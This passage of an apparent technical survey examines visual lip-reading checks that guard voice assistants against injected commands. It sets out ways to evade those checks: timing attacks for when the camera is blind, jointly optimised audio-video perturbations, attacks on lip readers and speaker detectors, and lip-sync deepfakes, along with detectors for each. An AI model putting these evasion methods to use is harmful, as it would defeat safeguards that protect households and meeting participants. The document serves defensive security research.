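Hands, cups and face masks hide the lips without stopping speech. In *Watch or Listen*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) pasted pictures of everyday objects over speakers' mouths in LRS2 clips, and added blur and visual noise. A lip reader's word error rate was 48% with the objects alone, 60% with the blur and noise alone, and 70% with the objects, blur and noise together.

Hong and colleagues also tested two earlier audiovisual recognisers, Conformer and V-CAFE, which had been trained to handle bad sound but not bad video. When only the video was bad, their error rates rose by about 5 percentage points. When both the sound and the video were bad, they did worse than a recogniser that used only the sound, at every noise level tested. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the models relying more on the video when the sound is poor, which leads to more errors if the video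 is poor too.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Restoring Speaking Lips from Occlusion for Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, covered the lips in about 30% of frames. This raised AV-HuBERT's word error rate from 10.62% to 13.87% when the noise was 5 dB louder than the speech, but left it at 3.48% when the noise was 10 dB quieter. The unchanged rate doesn't mean that a visual check would work, because the recogniser can get the words from the sound while the check depends on the video.

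Redrawing the hidden lips brought the error rate in loud noise down to 11.87%. A security check should never use this repair, because the program draws the missing mouth partly from the sound. If an attacker supplied the sound, the new lips would tend to match the attacker's command, and the check would be comparing the audio with a picture made partly from that audio.

The timing of the gap matters as well. *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Chang, Braga and colleagues, 2023) reports that dropping every second frame harms recognition only slightly compared with dropping half the frames in one block. A word check would probably follow the same pattern. If a man scratches his nose while saying "off", his hand may cover his mouth during the only word that distinguishes his command from its opposite.

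If the user's mouth is covered, an active speaker detector may classify the user as silent, and a synchrony check may give genuine speech a low score. A system like DVFA, which aligns words with silent video, may report that the user never said the words spoken behind the covering. All three would raise false alarms unless the software detected that the mouth was covered.

### Sound and picture out of step

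Microphones and cameras often deliver their signals at different times. People notice when the sound is more than 45 milliseconds early or more than 125 milliseconds late, according to *An Overview of Deep-Learning-Based Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement and Separation* (2020). Software can realign the streams, but according to the overview, this may fail in loud noise.

SyncNet tolerates a constant delay between audio and video but handles a changing one less well. For example, if a wireless camera's delay grows from 100 to 400 milliseconds during a command, no single offset fits the whole clip. *Dynamic Temporal Alignment of Speech to Lips* (2018) tested speech whose timing varied relative to the video. After SyncNet chose one offset per clip, 88% of frames were still misaligned enough for people to notice. A detector that uses SyncNet's confidence might flag such a clip even though the speech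 is genuine.

Detectors that compare sound and lip movements moment by moment, as C-MIND does, could be sensitive to constant delays too, unless they realign the streams first or train on delayed clips. *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2018) found that a speech recognition model that attended to each stream separately adapted to shifted video after one extra pass through the training data, while a model that joined the streams frame by frame still handled the shift poorly after several.

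A word check doesn't compare the timing of the audio and video, but the assistant normally uses the audio to decide when a command starts and ends. If the video arrives half a second late and the assistant cuts it at those times, the last word will be missing from the clip, and the check may reject a word the user said. Keeping an extra second of video at each end should prevent this.

### Reliability scores

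Hong and colleagues' proposed remedy was AV-RelScore, a recogniser that estimates how useful each stream is at every moment. It adjusts the features f of each stream with a reliability score s between 0 and 1:

f′ = f + s·f

A score of 0 leaves the features unchanged, and a score of 1 doubles them. In the published examples, the video's score was much lower when an object covered the lips than when the object sat slightly to one side.

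With both kinds of visual corruption and noise 5 dB louder than the speech, the Conformer baseline had a word error rate of 20.15%. Most of the improvement came from letting the model relate any moment of the audio to any moment of the video, which reduced the rate to 13.70%. Adding reliability scores, as AV-RelScore does, reduced it to 13.36%. An audio-only recogniser had an error rate of 17.58% in the same noise, but with clean sound it did slightly better than AV-RelScore, at 4.17% against 4.25%.

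M2S-AVSR estimates two things separately: the quality of the video and how well it matches the sound. If D is the average distance between the sound and lip features over a short period, the synchrony score is

g = 1 / (1 + D)

A distance of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8, and a distance of 4 gives 0.2. The recogniser combines this score with the quality score to decide how much of the video to use. In tests with masked lips, using both scores and the new visual encoder reduced the word error rate from 8.48% to 6.01%.

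However, if an attacker's sound conflicts with the user's lips, D rises and g falls, so the recogniser may make less use of the video just when the video could expose the attack. A separate check could use the same two scores to raise an alarm when good video conflicts with the sound, and to treat poor video as no evidence either way. The assistant would then need a rule for commands without usable video.

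### What a false-alarm rate means in a home

If a household gives 20 commands a day, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will stop an average of one genuine command a day.

Suppose also that one command in 10,000 is an attack and that the detector catches 90% of attacks. The attack rate is a guess, but the calculation shows why even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Out of a million commands:

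| Commands | Number | Calculation | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 × 0.90 | 90 |
| Genuine commands | 999,900 | 999,900 × 0.05 | 49,995 |

The share of alarms that are real is 90 / (90 + 49,995), or about 0.2%. At 20 commands a day, this household would face one attack and about 500 false alarms in 500 days. By the time the attack came, people might well have learned to dismiss the warning.

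Catching every attack would hardly help, because still only about 0.2% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would help much more, raising that share to about 0.9%. For half of alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine command in 11,000. Measuring a rate that low would take tens of thousands of genuine commands, and the LRS3 test set has only 1,321 clips.

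Checking only risky commands also raises the share of alarms that are real. Suppose the household gives one risky command a day, such as opening the garage door, and the attacker targets only those commands. In 500 days there are 500 risky commands, one of them an attack. The detector would raise about 25 false alarms (499 × 0.05) and catch the attack with a probability of 0.9. About 3.5% of alarms would be real, and a false alarm would come every 20 days instead of every day.

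### What to do when there is no usable video

An assistant that can't see the speaker's mouth could obey the command, refuse it, or ask for confirmation if the command is risky. The table compares these policies for a household where the camera has no usable view during 6 of the 20 daily commands. As before, one command a day is risky, and the false-alarm rate is 5% when the video is usable. Under the third policy, the assistant runs the visual check only on risky commands.

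| Policy | Genuine commands interrupted per day | Commands an attacker can give in an empty room |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 | All |
| Refuse | 6 + 0.7 = 6.7 | None |
| Confirm if risky | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 | Harmless ones, and risky ones if the attacker can fake the confirmation |

If the assistant obeys commands when the camera has no usable view, attackers can evade the detector by choosing when to attack. If attacks came at random times, the camera would have a usable view during 70% of them and the detector would catch 90% of those, or 63% overall. But someone using a compromised loudspeaker can wait until the room is empty or dark, and the detector will then catch nothing. A visitor could get the same result by turning the device to face the wall.

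An attacker might also use the assistant to disable the check. If the assistant obeys "turn off the lights" without a check, the room goes dark and the camera may no longer capture the speaker's mouth. The attacker can then issue the command "open the garage door". Esposito and colleagues turned off lights with self-issued commands, so the first step is plausible. A rule about risky commands should also cover actions that could keep the camera from capturing the mouth.

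Speech recognition research has a different goal. Chang and colleagues call a recogniser robust if adding video can only help it. In one of their tests, a model trained on sound and video had a word error rate of 51.53% when it received only noisy sound, compared with 46.38% for the same design trained on sound alone. They solve this by putting an audiovisual model on top of an audio model and bypassing the audiovisual model when video is missing. This is sensible for captioning a meeting after someone turns off their camera, but a voice assistant that falls back to sound alone is following the "obey" policy unless a separate rule stops the command.

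Refusing commands when the camera can't see the speaker's mouth is safest against these attacks, but it would make the assistant useless to someone calling from the next room or using a phone in a pocket. Asking the user to confirm only risky commands seems the best compromise. In the example, this would interrupt the household about once every three days. The confirmation shouldn't rely on a spoken "yes", because an attacker who can inject a command can inject the answer too. A tap on a screen that names the action would be harder to fake through sound.

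### Users with atypical mouth movements

Facial paralysis, Parkinson's disease, a stroke or surgery can make a person's lips move less than usual, or differently. A detector trained mostly on typical speakers could treat these differences as a mismatch between the audio and the video. The problem would be harder for people who use speech-generating devices, because their genuine voice comes from a loudspeaker and their lips may not move at all. A veil or medical mask can hide the mouth completely. No published study seems to have measured the false-alarm rate of a visual check for any of these groups.

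An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 60% of commands from 2% of users and 3.9% of commands from everyone else. The average is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 3.9%, or about 5%. At 20 commands a day, most users would lose fewer than one a day on average, but those in the smaller group would lose 12.

Training on more varied speakers should help, and a threshold that adapts to each enrolled user might too. Neither would help someone whose lips don't move, and turning the check off for that person would bring back the risks of the "obey" policy. Some users could wear a vibration sensor instead of relying on the camera, and others could confirm risky commands with a button or an accessible switch. Users should be able to choose these alternatives without first failing the visual check. Blind users may also need them, because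 they have less reason to face a screen.

### Privacy and suitable devices

A camera that checks every command also records people who haven't agreed to it, such as guests and children. Two research collections have safeguards against similar problems. The recordings that Su and colleagues released show only the main speakers' faces, without the people behind them. The licence for the collection in *Revisiting Active Speaker Detection* forbids surveillance and facial recognition. A voice assistant could go further by processing the mouth region on the device, keeping only the score and deleting the pictures. It could also leave the camera off until it detects the wake word, provided the camera starts quickly enough to record the whole command.

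Even so, some people will close the camera's shutter. If the assistant refused every command without video, they couldn't use it by voice, and if it obeyed every such command, they would have no protection. If it asked for confirmation of risky commands, they could keep the shutter closed and would only occasionally need to tap to confirm.

Google's Nest Hub Max is the clearest example of a product that uses a camera to decide who is speaking, through its Look and Talk feature, but it does not use the camera to check spoken commands. Phones, tablets and laptops usually have a front camera, but the camera of a phone lying on a table may face the ceiling. No manufacturer seems to have announced an assistant that compares the recognised words with the user's lip movements.

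Cars may be a better place to start. Daou and colleagues say car cabins typically use near-infrared cameras, which work day and night. The driver also sits at a fairly constant distance from the camera, and the list of car commands can be short. A passenger might still be out of the camera's view, so the car would need the same policy for missing video as a smart display.

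## Attackers who alter the video as well as the sound

Clear video of a mouth protects the assistant only if it shows someone who was really speaking in front of the camera. In Case 4, the attacker controls the video too. The difficulty of the attack depends on whether the attacker has to change what the camera films or can alter the data afterwards.

### Access to the camera

An attacker who can only play sound in a room can't create Case 4, because a compromised loudspeaker doesn't change the video. At most, the attacker can pick a moment when the camera has a poor view, or a false command that resembles what the user is likely to say. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which deals with systems that verify a speaker's identity, treats playing sound in a room and feeding audio directly into the system as separate scenarios.

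An attacker who can also place something in front of the camera could try a printed pattern designed to mislead the detector. The pattern would have to work at different distances and angles and in changing light. If the system keeps only a small square around the lips, the pattern would also have to appear inside that square, because a pattern on the wall behind the user would be cropped out.

Showing the camera a recording of a face on a tablet is a much simpler attack. If the person in the recording says the command aloud, the lips and the sound match. A television in the camera's view could have the same effect without any tampering, for example when an actor in an advertisement orders goods aloud. Matching the face to an enrolled user, as Google's Look and Talk does, should exclude the actor but not a recording of the owner. Adding a microphone array that recognises loudspeakers, or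 sonar that senses a physical mouth, might catch both, but nobody seems to have tested these combinations on a voice assistant.

Someone who supplies a video file can set every audio sample and every pixel. A live call allows almost as much control, although compression may remove some fine detail. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) assumes an attacker of this kind, who mixes synthetic speech into the soundtrack, lays text over the frames, or does both before a model processes the video. This attacker doesn't know the model's parameters and doesn't have to hide the speech. Criminals already impersonate people on calls. Ranga (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Phoneme-Temporal and Identity-Dynamic Analysis*, cites a multinational organisation that reportedly lost about $25 million in February 2024 after an employee, rather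 than a voice assistant, mistook deepfakes for senior executives.

A forged video should matter only if the assistant accepts commands from the person in it. Suppose a woman asks her smart display to summarise a video from a stranger. The display can check her request with its own camera, which the stranger doesn't control, and treat everything in the video as material to summarise. An agent that takes instructions from remote participants in a meeting has no camera of its own on them, so it must rely on the video from each speaker's computer. An assistant on a tablet at home has the same problem if a malicious app alters the camera's picture before the assistant receives it.

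### Fooling the recogniser and the detector together

An attacker who knows about the visual check has to cause the wrong recognition and also keep the detector's score normal. In general form, the problem is to

minimise J(f(a + δₐ, v + δᵥ), z) + λ·D, subject to max|δₐ| ≤ εₐ and max|δᵥ| ≤ εᵥ

Here D is the detector's suspicion score, and εₐ and εᵥ limit the changes to the sound and the video. The other symbols mean the same as in the attack on SyncNet's confidence score. The attacker only has to keep D below the alarm threshold, so the sound and video don't need to match perfectly.

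Most of the detectors described so far are neural networks, which are differentiable, so an attacker who has a detector's parameters can calculate its gradient. The attacker can add this gradient to the recogniser's, which makes the detector one more term in the search. As an invented example, suppose that λ is 1 and that brightening one pixel lowers the recogniser's error measure by 3 and raises D by 1. The total falls by 2, so the change is worth making. If brightening another pixel lowers the error by 1 but raises D by 4, the total rises by 3, and the attacker would do better to darken that pixel.

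An attacker who can alter the video also has more values to change. One second of mouth video, at 25 frames of 96 by 96 greyscale pixels, contains 230,400 values, compared with 16,000 samples in a second of sound.

Some steps in a real system, such as choosing the final words of a transcript, aren't differentiable. This may slow the attacker down, but it isn't a reliable defense. For the *Push-Pull* experiments on active speaker detection, Chen and colleagues rewrote parts of TalkNet's processing so they could calculate gradients through the whole system.

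An attacker without access to the camera can still try to improve the synchrony score by adjusting the perturbation, because the score depends on the sound. With a word check, further changes to the sound don't help once the recogniser outputs the false command z. The attacker then has to alter the video until the lips appear to form z, or choose a z that already fits the user's lips. Judging from how the checks work, the word check is the better defence against anyone who can't reach the camera.

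An attacker who doesn't know the detector can't compute its gradient, but can calculate a perturbation on a substitute model and use it on the detector. This barely worked on TalkNet, although one substitute differed from it only in lacking the layer that relates sound to video, and the other only in the form of its sound input. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain and colleagues also found limited transfer between models with different architectures and encoders. But perturbations did transfer between the event recognisers that Zhang and colleagues tested, so keeping the detector secret may not protect it.

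The other option is trial and error. The attacker learns little from each attempt if the assistant only obeys or refuses, and repeated attempts in the victim's home might attract attention. But the attacker can buy the same product and experiment on it in private.

### Attacks on lip readers

FATALRead, an attack published in 2022, fooled networks that identify single words from silent video. Its test clips came from LRW, the BBC collection that Ma and colleagues used. Lip-reading networks are harder to attack than image classifiers because they follow movement over time and because the lips fill only a small region of each frame.

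The attack succeeded more often when it used the lip reader's raw scores than when it used the probabilities calculated from them, probably because a confident model's probabilities barely change when its raw scores change slightly. If one word's raw score is 10 above that of its only rival, its probability is 99.995%. Cutting the lead to 9 lowers the probability only to 99.988%, which gives the attack's search very little guidance.

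FATALRead also got past well-known defences that transform the picture to remove a perturbation. A word check is therefore not safe from someone who can alter the pixels, even if its lip reader doesn't use the audio. But an attacker in Case 4 would need to make a face appear to say "open the garage door", which is harder than causing an error on a single word.

Mishra and colleagues' attack, DARE, is closer to the joint problem because it targeted an audiovisual speech recogniser and a detection network together, also on LRW. A defender needs to know how much larger the changes have to be when the attack must also fool the detector, and how many attacks fail because of that. Results on single-word clips don't establish this for a whole spoken command.

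### Attacks on active speaker detection

When the *Push-Pull* attacks altered both the audio and the video, TalkNet's average precision fell to 65.2%. Random guessing would score about 50%, because half of the 450 test clips showed someone speaking.

For a voice assistant, the dangerous error is classifying a silent person as speaking. Average precision doesn't show how often this happened, because the attacks also pushed speaking clips towards "silent". The evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes is also limited. Five volunteers compared 12 pairs of clips and matched them correctly 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

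Chen and colleagues then tried to make TalkNet more robust by adding four terms to the quantity it minimises in training. The first pushes the features of speech and silence apart within each stream. The second brings the average sound features of speech closer to the average video features of speech, and does the same for silence. The third reduces the distance between the sound and video features of each frame. The fourth draws features of the same class closer together. The table gives average precision for some combinations of these terms against an attacker who knew all the model's parameters and altered both streams with PGD, a multi-step method.

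| Training | No attack | Both streams attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original TalkNet | 92.6% | 47.8% |
| Best adversarial training | 92.2% | 60.0% |
| Speech and silence apart | 92.1% | 81.0% |
| Average sound and video together | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| Both of these terms | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| Speech and silence apart, plus the frame-by-frame term | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| The same two terms with adversarial training | 91.7% | 100.0% |

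The best pair of terms beat adversarial training by 33.14 percentage points, with almost no loss of performance in ordinary use. Scores under attack can be higher than scores without an attack because the attacks used only clips that every model had already classified correctly.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, two terms that each raised the score to at least 74% on their own left TalkNet almost as vulnerable as before when combined. There is no obvious reason for them to cancel out, so the gains may depend on details of the training or on particular attacks getting stuck. Second, the attacks were designed to increase TalkNet's ordinary training error, and none targeted the feature structure that the new terms create. The temporal dependency defence looked strong until other researchers designed a better attack for it, and this defence needs the same kind of test.

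The frame-by-frame term does the opposite of Tian and Xu's defence, which pushes sound and video features apart. Both methods reportedly improve robustness. If both results are correct, the frame-by-frame approach might suit a visual check better, since it should make a mismatch between sound and video easier to notice.

### A mouth made to fit the command

An attacker with access to the video can use lip-sync software instead of searching for hidden perturbations. The software takes a video of the owner and a recorded command, and redraws the mouth so that it appears to speak the command. *Lips Are Lying* (Liu, She and colleagues, 2024) reports that MakeItTalk, an early system of this kind, needs only one photograph and a piece of audio, but handles sounds like "b" and "f" poorly.

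Later generators train directly on the qualities that a visual check measures. Wav2Lip trains with a second network that tests whether the mouth matches the sound, much as a synchrony check does. TalkLip focuses on the content of the lip movements, which a word check also examines. A good forgery should therefore pass active speaker detection, score well on synchrony and fit the recognised words, even if the attacker knows nothing about the particular detector.

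Forging the lip movements works best if the command is plainly audible. Suppose the attacker disguises it, so that a listener hears "set a timer for ten minutes" while the recogniser outputs "open the garage door". If the forged lips form the timer sentence, the word check should detect that they don't match the transcript. A good synchrony check should detect the mismatch with the sound if they form the garage command instead. An assistant that ran both checks would force the attacker to give up the disguise, find two sentences that look alike on the lips, or defeat one of the checks with a further perturbation.

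No published study seems to have tested this combination. The attacker also loses nothing by giving up the disguise if the room is empty, or if a malicious app inserts the command digitally and nobody hears it. The disguise matters more in a meeting, where without it other people would hear a participant tell the agent to forward confidential files.

### What forgery detectors measure

To catch a well-made forgery, the assistant needs a detector that checks something other than whether the lip movements and sound roughly match in time. Liu and colleagues' detector, LipFD, analyzes several video frames together with a spectrogram, which shows the sound's energy at each frequency over time. One part of the network looks for combinations that natural speech doesn't produce, such as strong high-frequency sound while the mouth is closed, or lips that suddenly open when there is hardly any sound.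 Another part analyzes the lips, the face and the whole head separately and learns how much weight to give each.

Liu and colleagues made forgeries with MakeItTalk, Wav2Lip, TalkLip and SadTalker. LipFD's average accuracy in detecting forgeries was over 95%, but on WeChat video calls it was 90.2% at best. Delays and poor transmission would tend to disturb both the picture and its timing.

Zong and colleagues tested their detector, C-MIND, on forged lip movements as well as replaced speech. It caught 95% of Wav2Lip forgeries made with another person's voice and 93% of those made with the same person's voice. Ten human judges caught most clips where the lips didn't match the speech, but only 37% and 35% of these two kinds of forgery, so a person watching a meeting would be a poor backup for the software.

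C-MIND, a detector trained on Wav2Lip forgeries, caught 519 of 627 forgeries (83%) made with Video-Retalking, a generator missing from its training data. At that rate, an attacker who made four independent attempts would have about a 53% chance (1 − 0.83⁴) of getting at least one through. Attempts by the same attacker might not be independent, but an attacker with a copy of the detector could also test forgeries in advance and discard those it catches.

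One of the simpler detectors in the same study summarised whole clips before comparing them, and so missed nearly all the replaced speech, but it still caught 82% to 83% of the Wav2Lip forgeries. Since it was poor at noticing a mismatch, it was probably detecting traces that Wav2Lip leaves in the picture. C-MIND may partly depend on such traces too. Another generator would leave different ones, which may explain why performance drops.

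### Newer generators

Wav2Lip (2020) and Video-Retalking (2022) belong to an older family of generators. Recent systems such as Diff2Lip and LatentSync use diffusion, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. *LoCC* (2026) describes these newer forgeries as harder to detect and adds that people also make them with text-to-video models. According to *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026), diffusion generators produce more realistic texture and steadier lips, and reduce the mismatches between speech sounds and mouth shapes that earlier detectors relied on.

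Their results for LipFD are a reason to be cautious about published accuracy figures. The detector averaged 63% in their tests and performed near or below chance on two of three datasets. A faulty reproduction seems unlikely, since three of the researchers had also worked on LipFD.

She and colleagues propose a different sign of forgery. People's heads move slightly as they talk, in step with the rhythm and emphasis of their speech. A lip-sync generator usually controls the two separately: the sound determines the lips, while the head keeps its movement from the original video, copies another video or follows a separate prediction. Their detector, LipDA, turns the lip movement and the head movement into lists of numbers and measures the distance d between them. Training reduces

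d² for genuine videos, and max(γ − d², 0) for forgeries

where γ is a fixed margin. This is close to the way SyncNet learns, with head movement in place of sound. LipDA reached an AUC above 0.97. The researchers also built a collection of 16,000 forgeries from 15 generators, a much wider range than in the tests of LipFD or C-MIND.

This stage of LipDA uses no sound, so perturbing the audio can't affect it. It is well suited to detecting Wav2Lip forgeries, because the head in them still moves as it did during some other sentence. But generators improved their synchrony by training against networks that measure it, and developers could do the same with head movement. LipDA would also accept a genuine recording of the owner shown on a tablet, because the head and lips in it moved together.

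Other researchers are looking for signs of forgery that hold across generators. *LADDER* (2026) follows only the vertical movement of 64 points on the lips and needs neither pictures nor sound once it has their positions. It finds that the size of the movement is an unreliable clue, because forged mouths move more than real ones with three of the five generators tested but less with one called IP-LAP. A measure of how the variation changes from position to speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration was higher for forgeries from all five. *LADDER* doesn't have the best AUC on clean video, and the paper cautions that language affects the results. Tracking points instead of pictures could still appeal to households worried about privacy.

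In *Do You See What I Say?*, Bora, Dhamija and colleagues (2025) use the internal features of a trained lip reader to detect forgeries. They report that their detector, FauxNet, consistently beats earlier methods on forgeries it wasn't trained to recognise. An assistant that already runs a lip reader for a word check might be able to use it to detect forgeries too, although an attack on the lip reader could then weaken both checks.

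Specific mouth shapes may also remain useful. Ranga finds that forgeries often get the lips wrong for "p", "b", "m", "f", "v" and "o", for example by failing to close them completely. She et al. are more pessimistic about this clue, perhaps because they studied different generators. If the clue remains reliable, an assistant that asks the user to say a phrase before a risky action could choose one with several closed-lip sounds, which an attacker would have to forge correctly within seconds.

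However, a better generator doesn't give an attacker access to the camera. On a home device, preventing other apps from altering the video between the camera and the assistant would stop digital forgeries of any quality, but an attacker could still play a forged video on a screen held in front of the lens. An agent in an online meeting can't control the remote participant's computer, so it has to rely on detecting forgeries or ask for confirmation through another channel.
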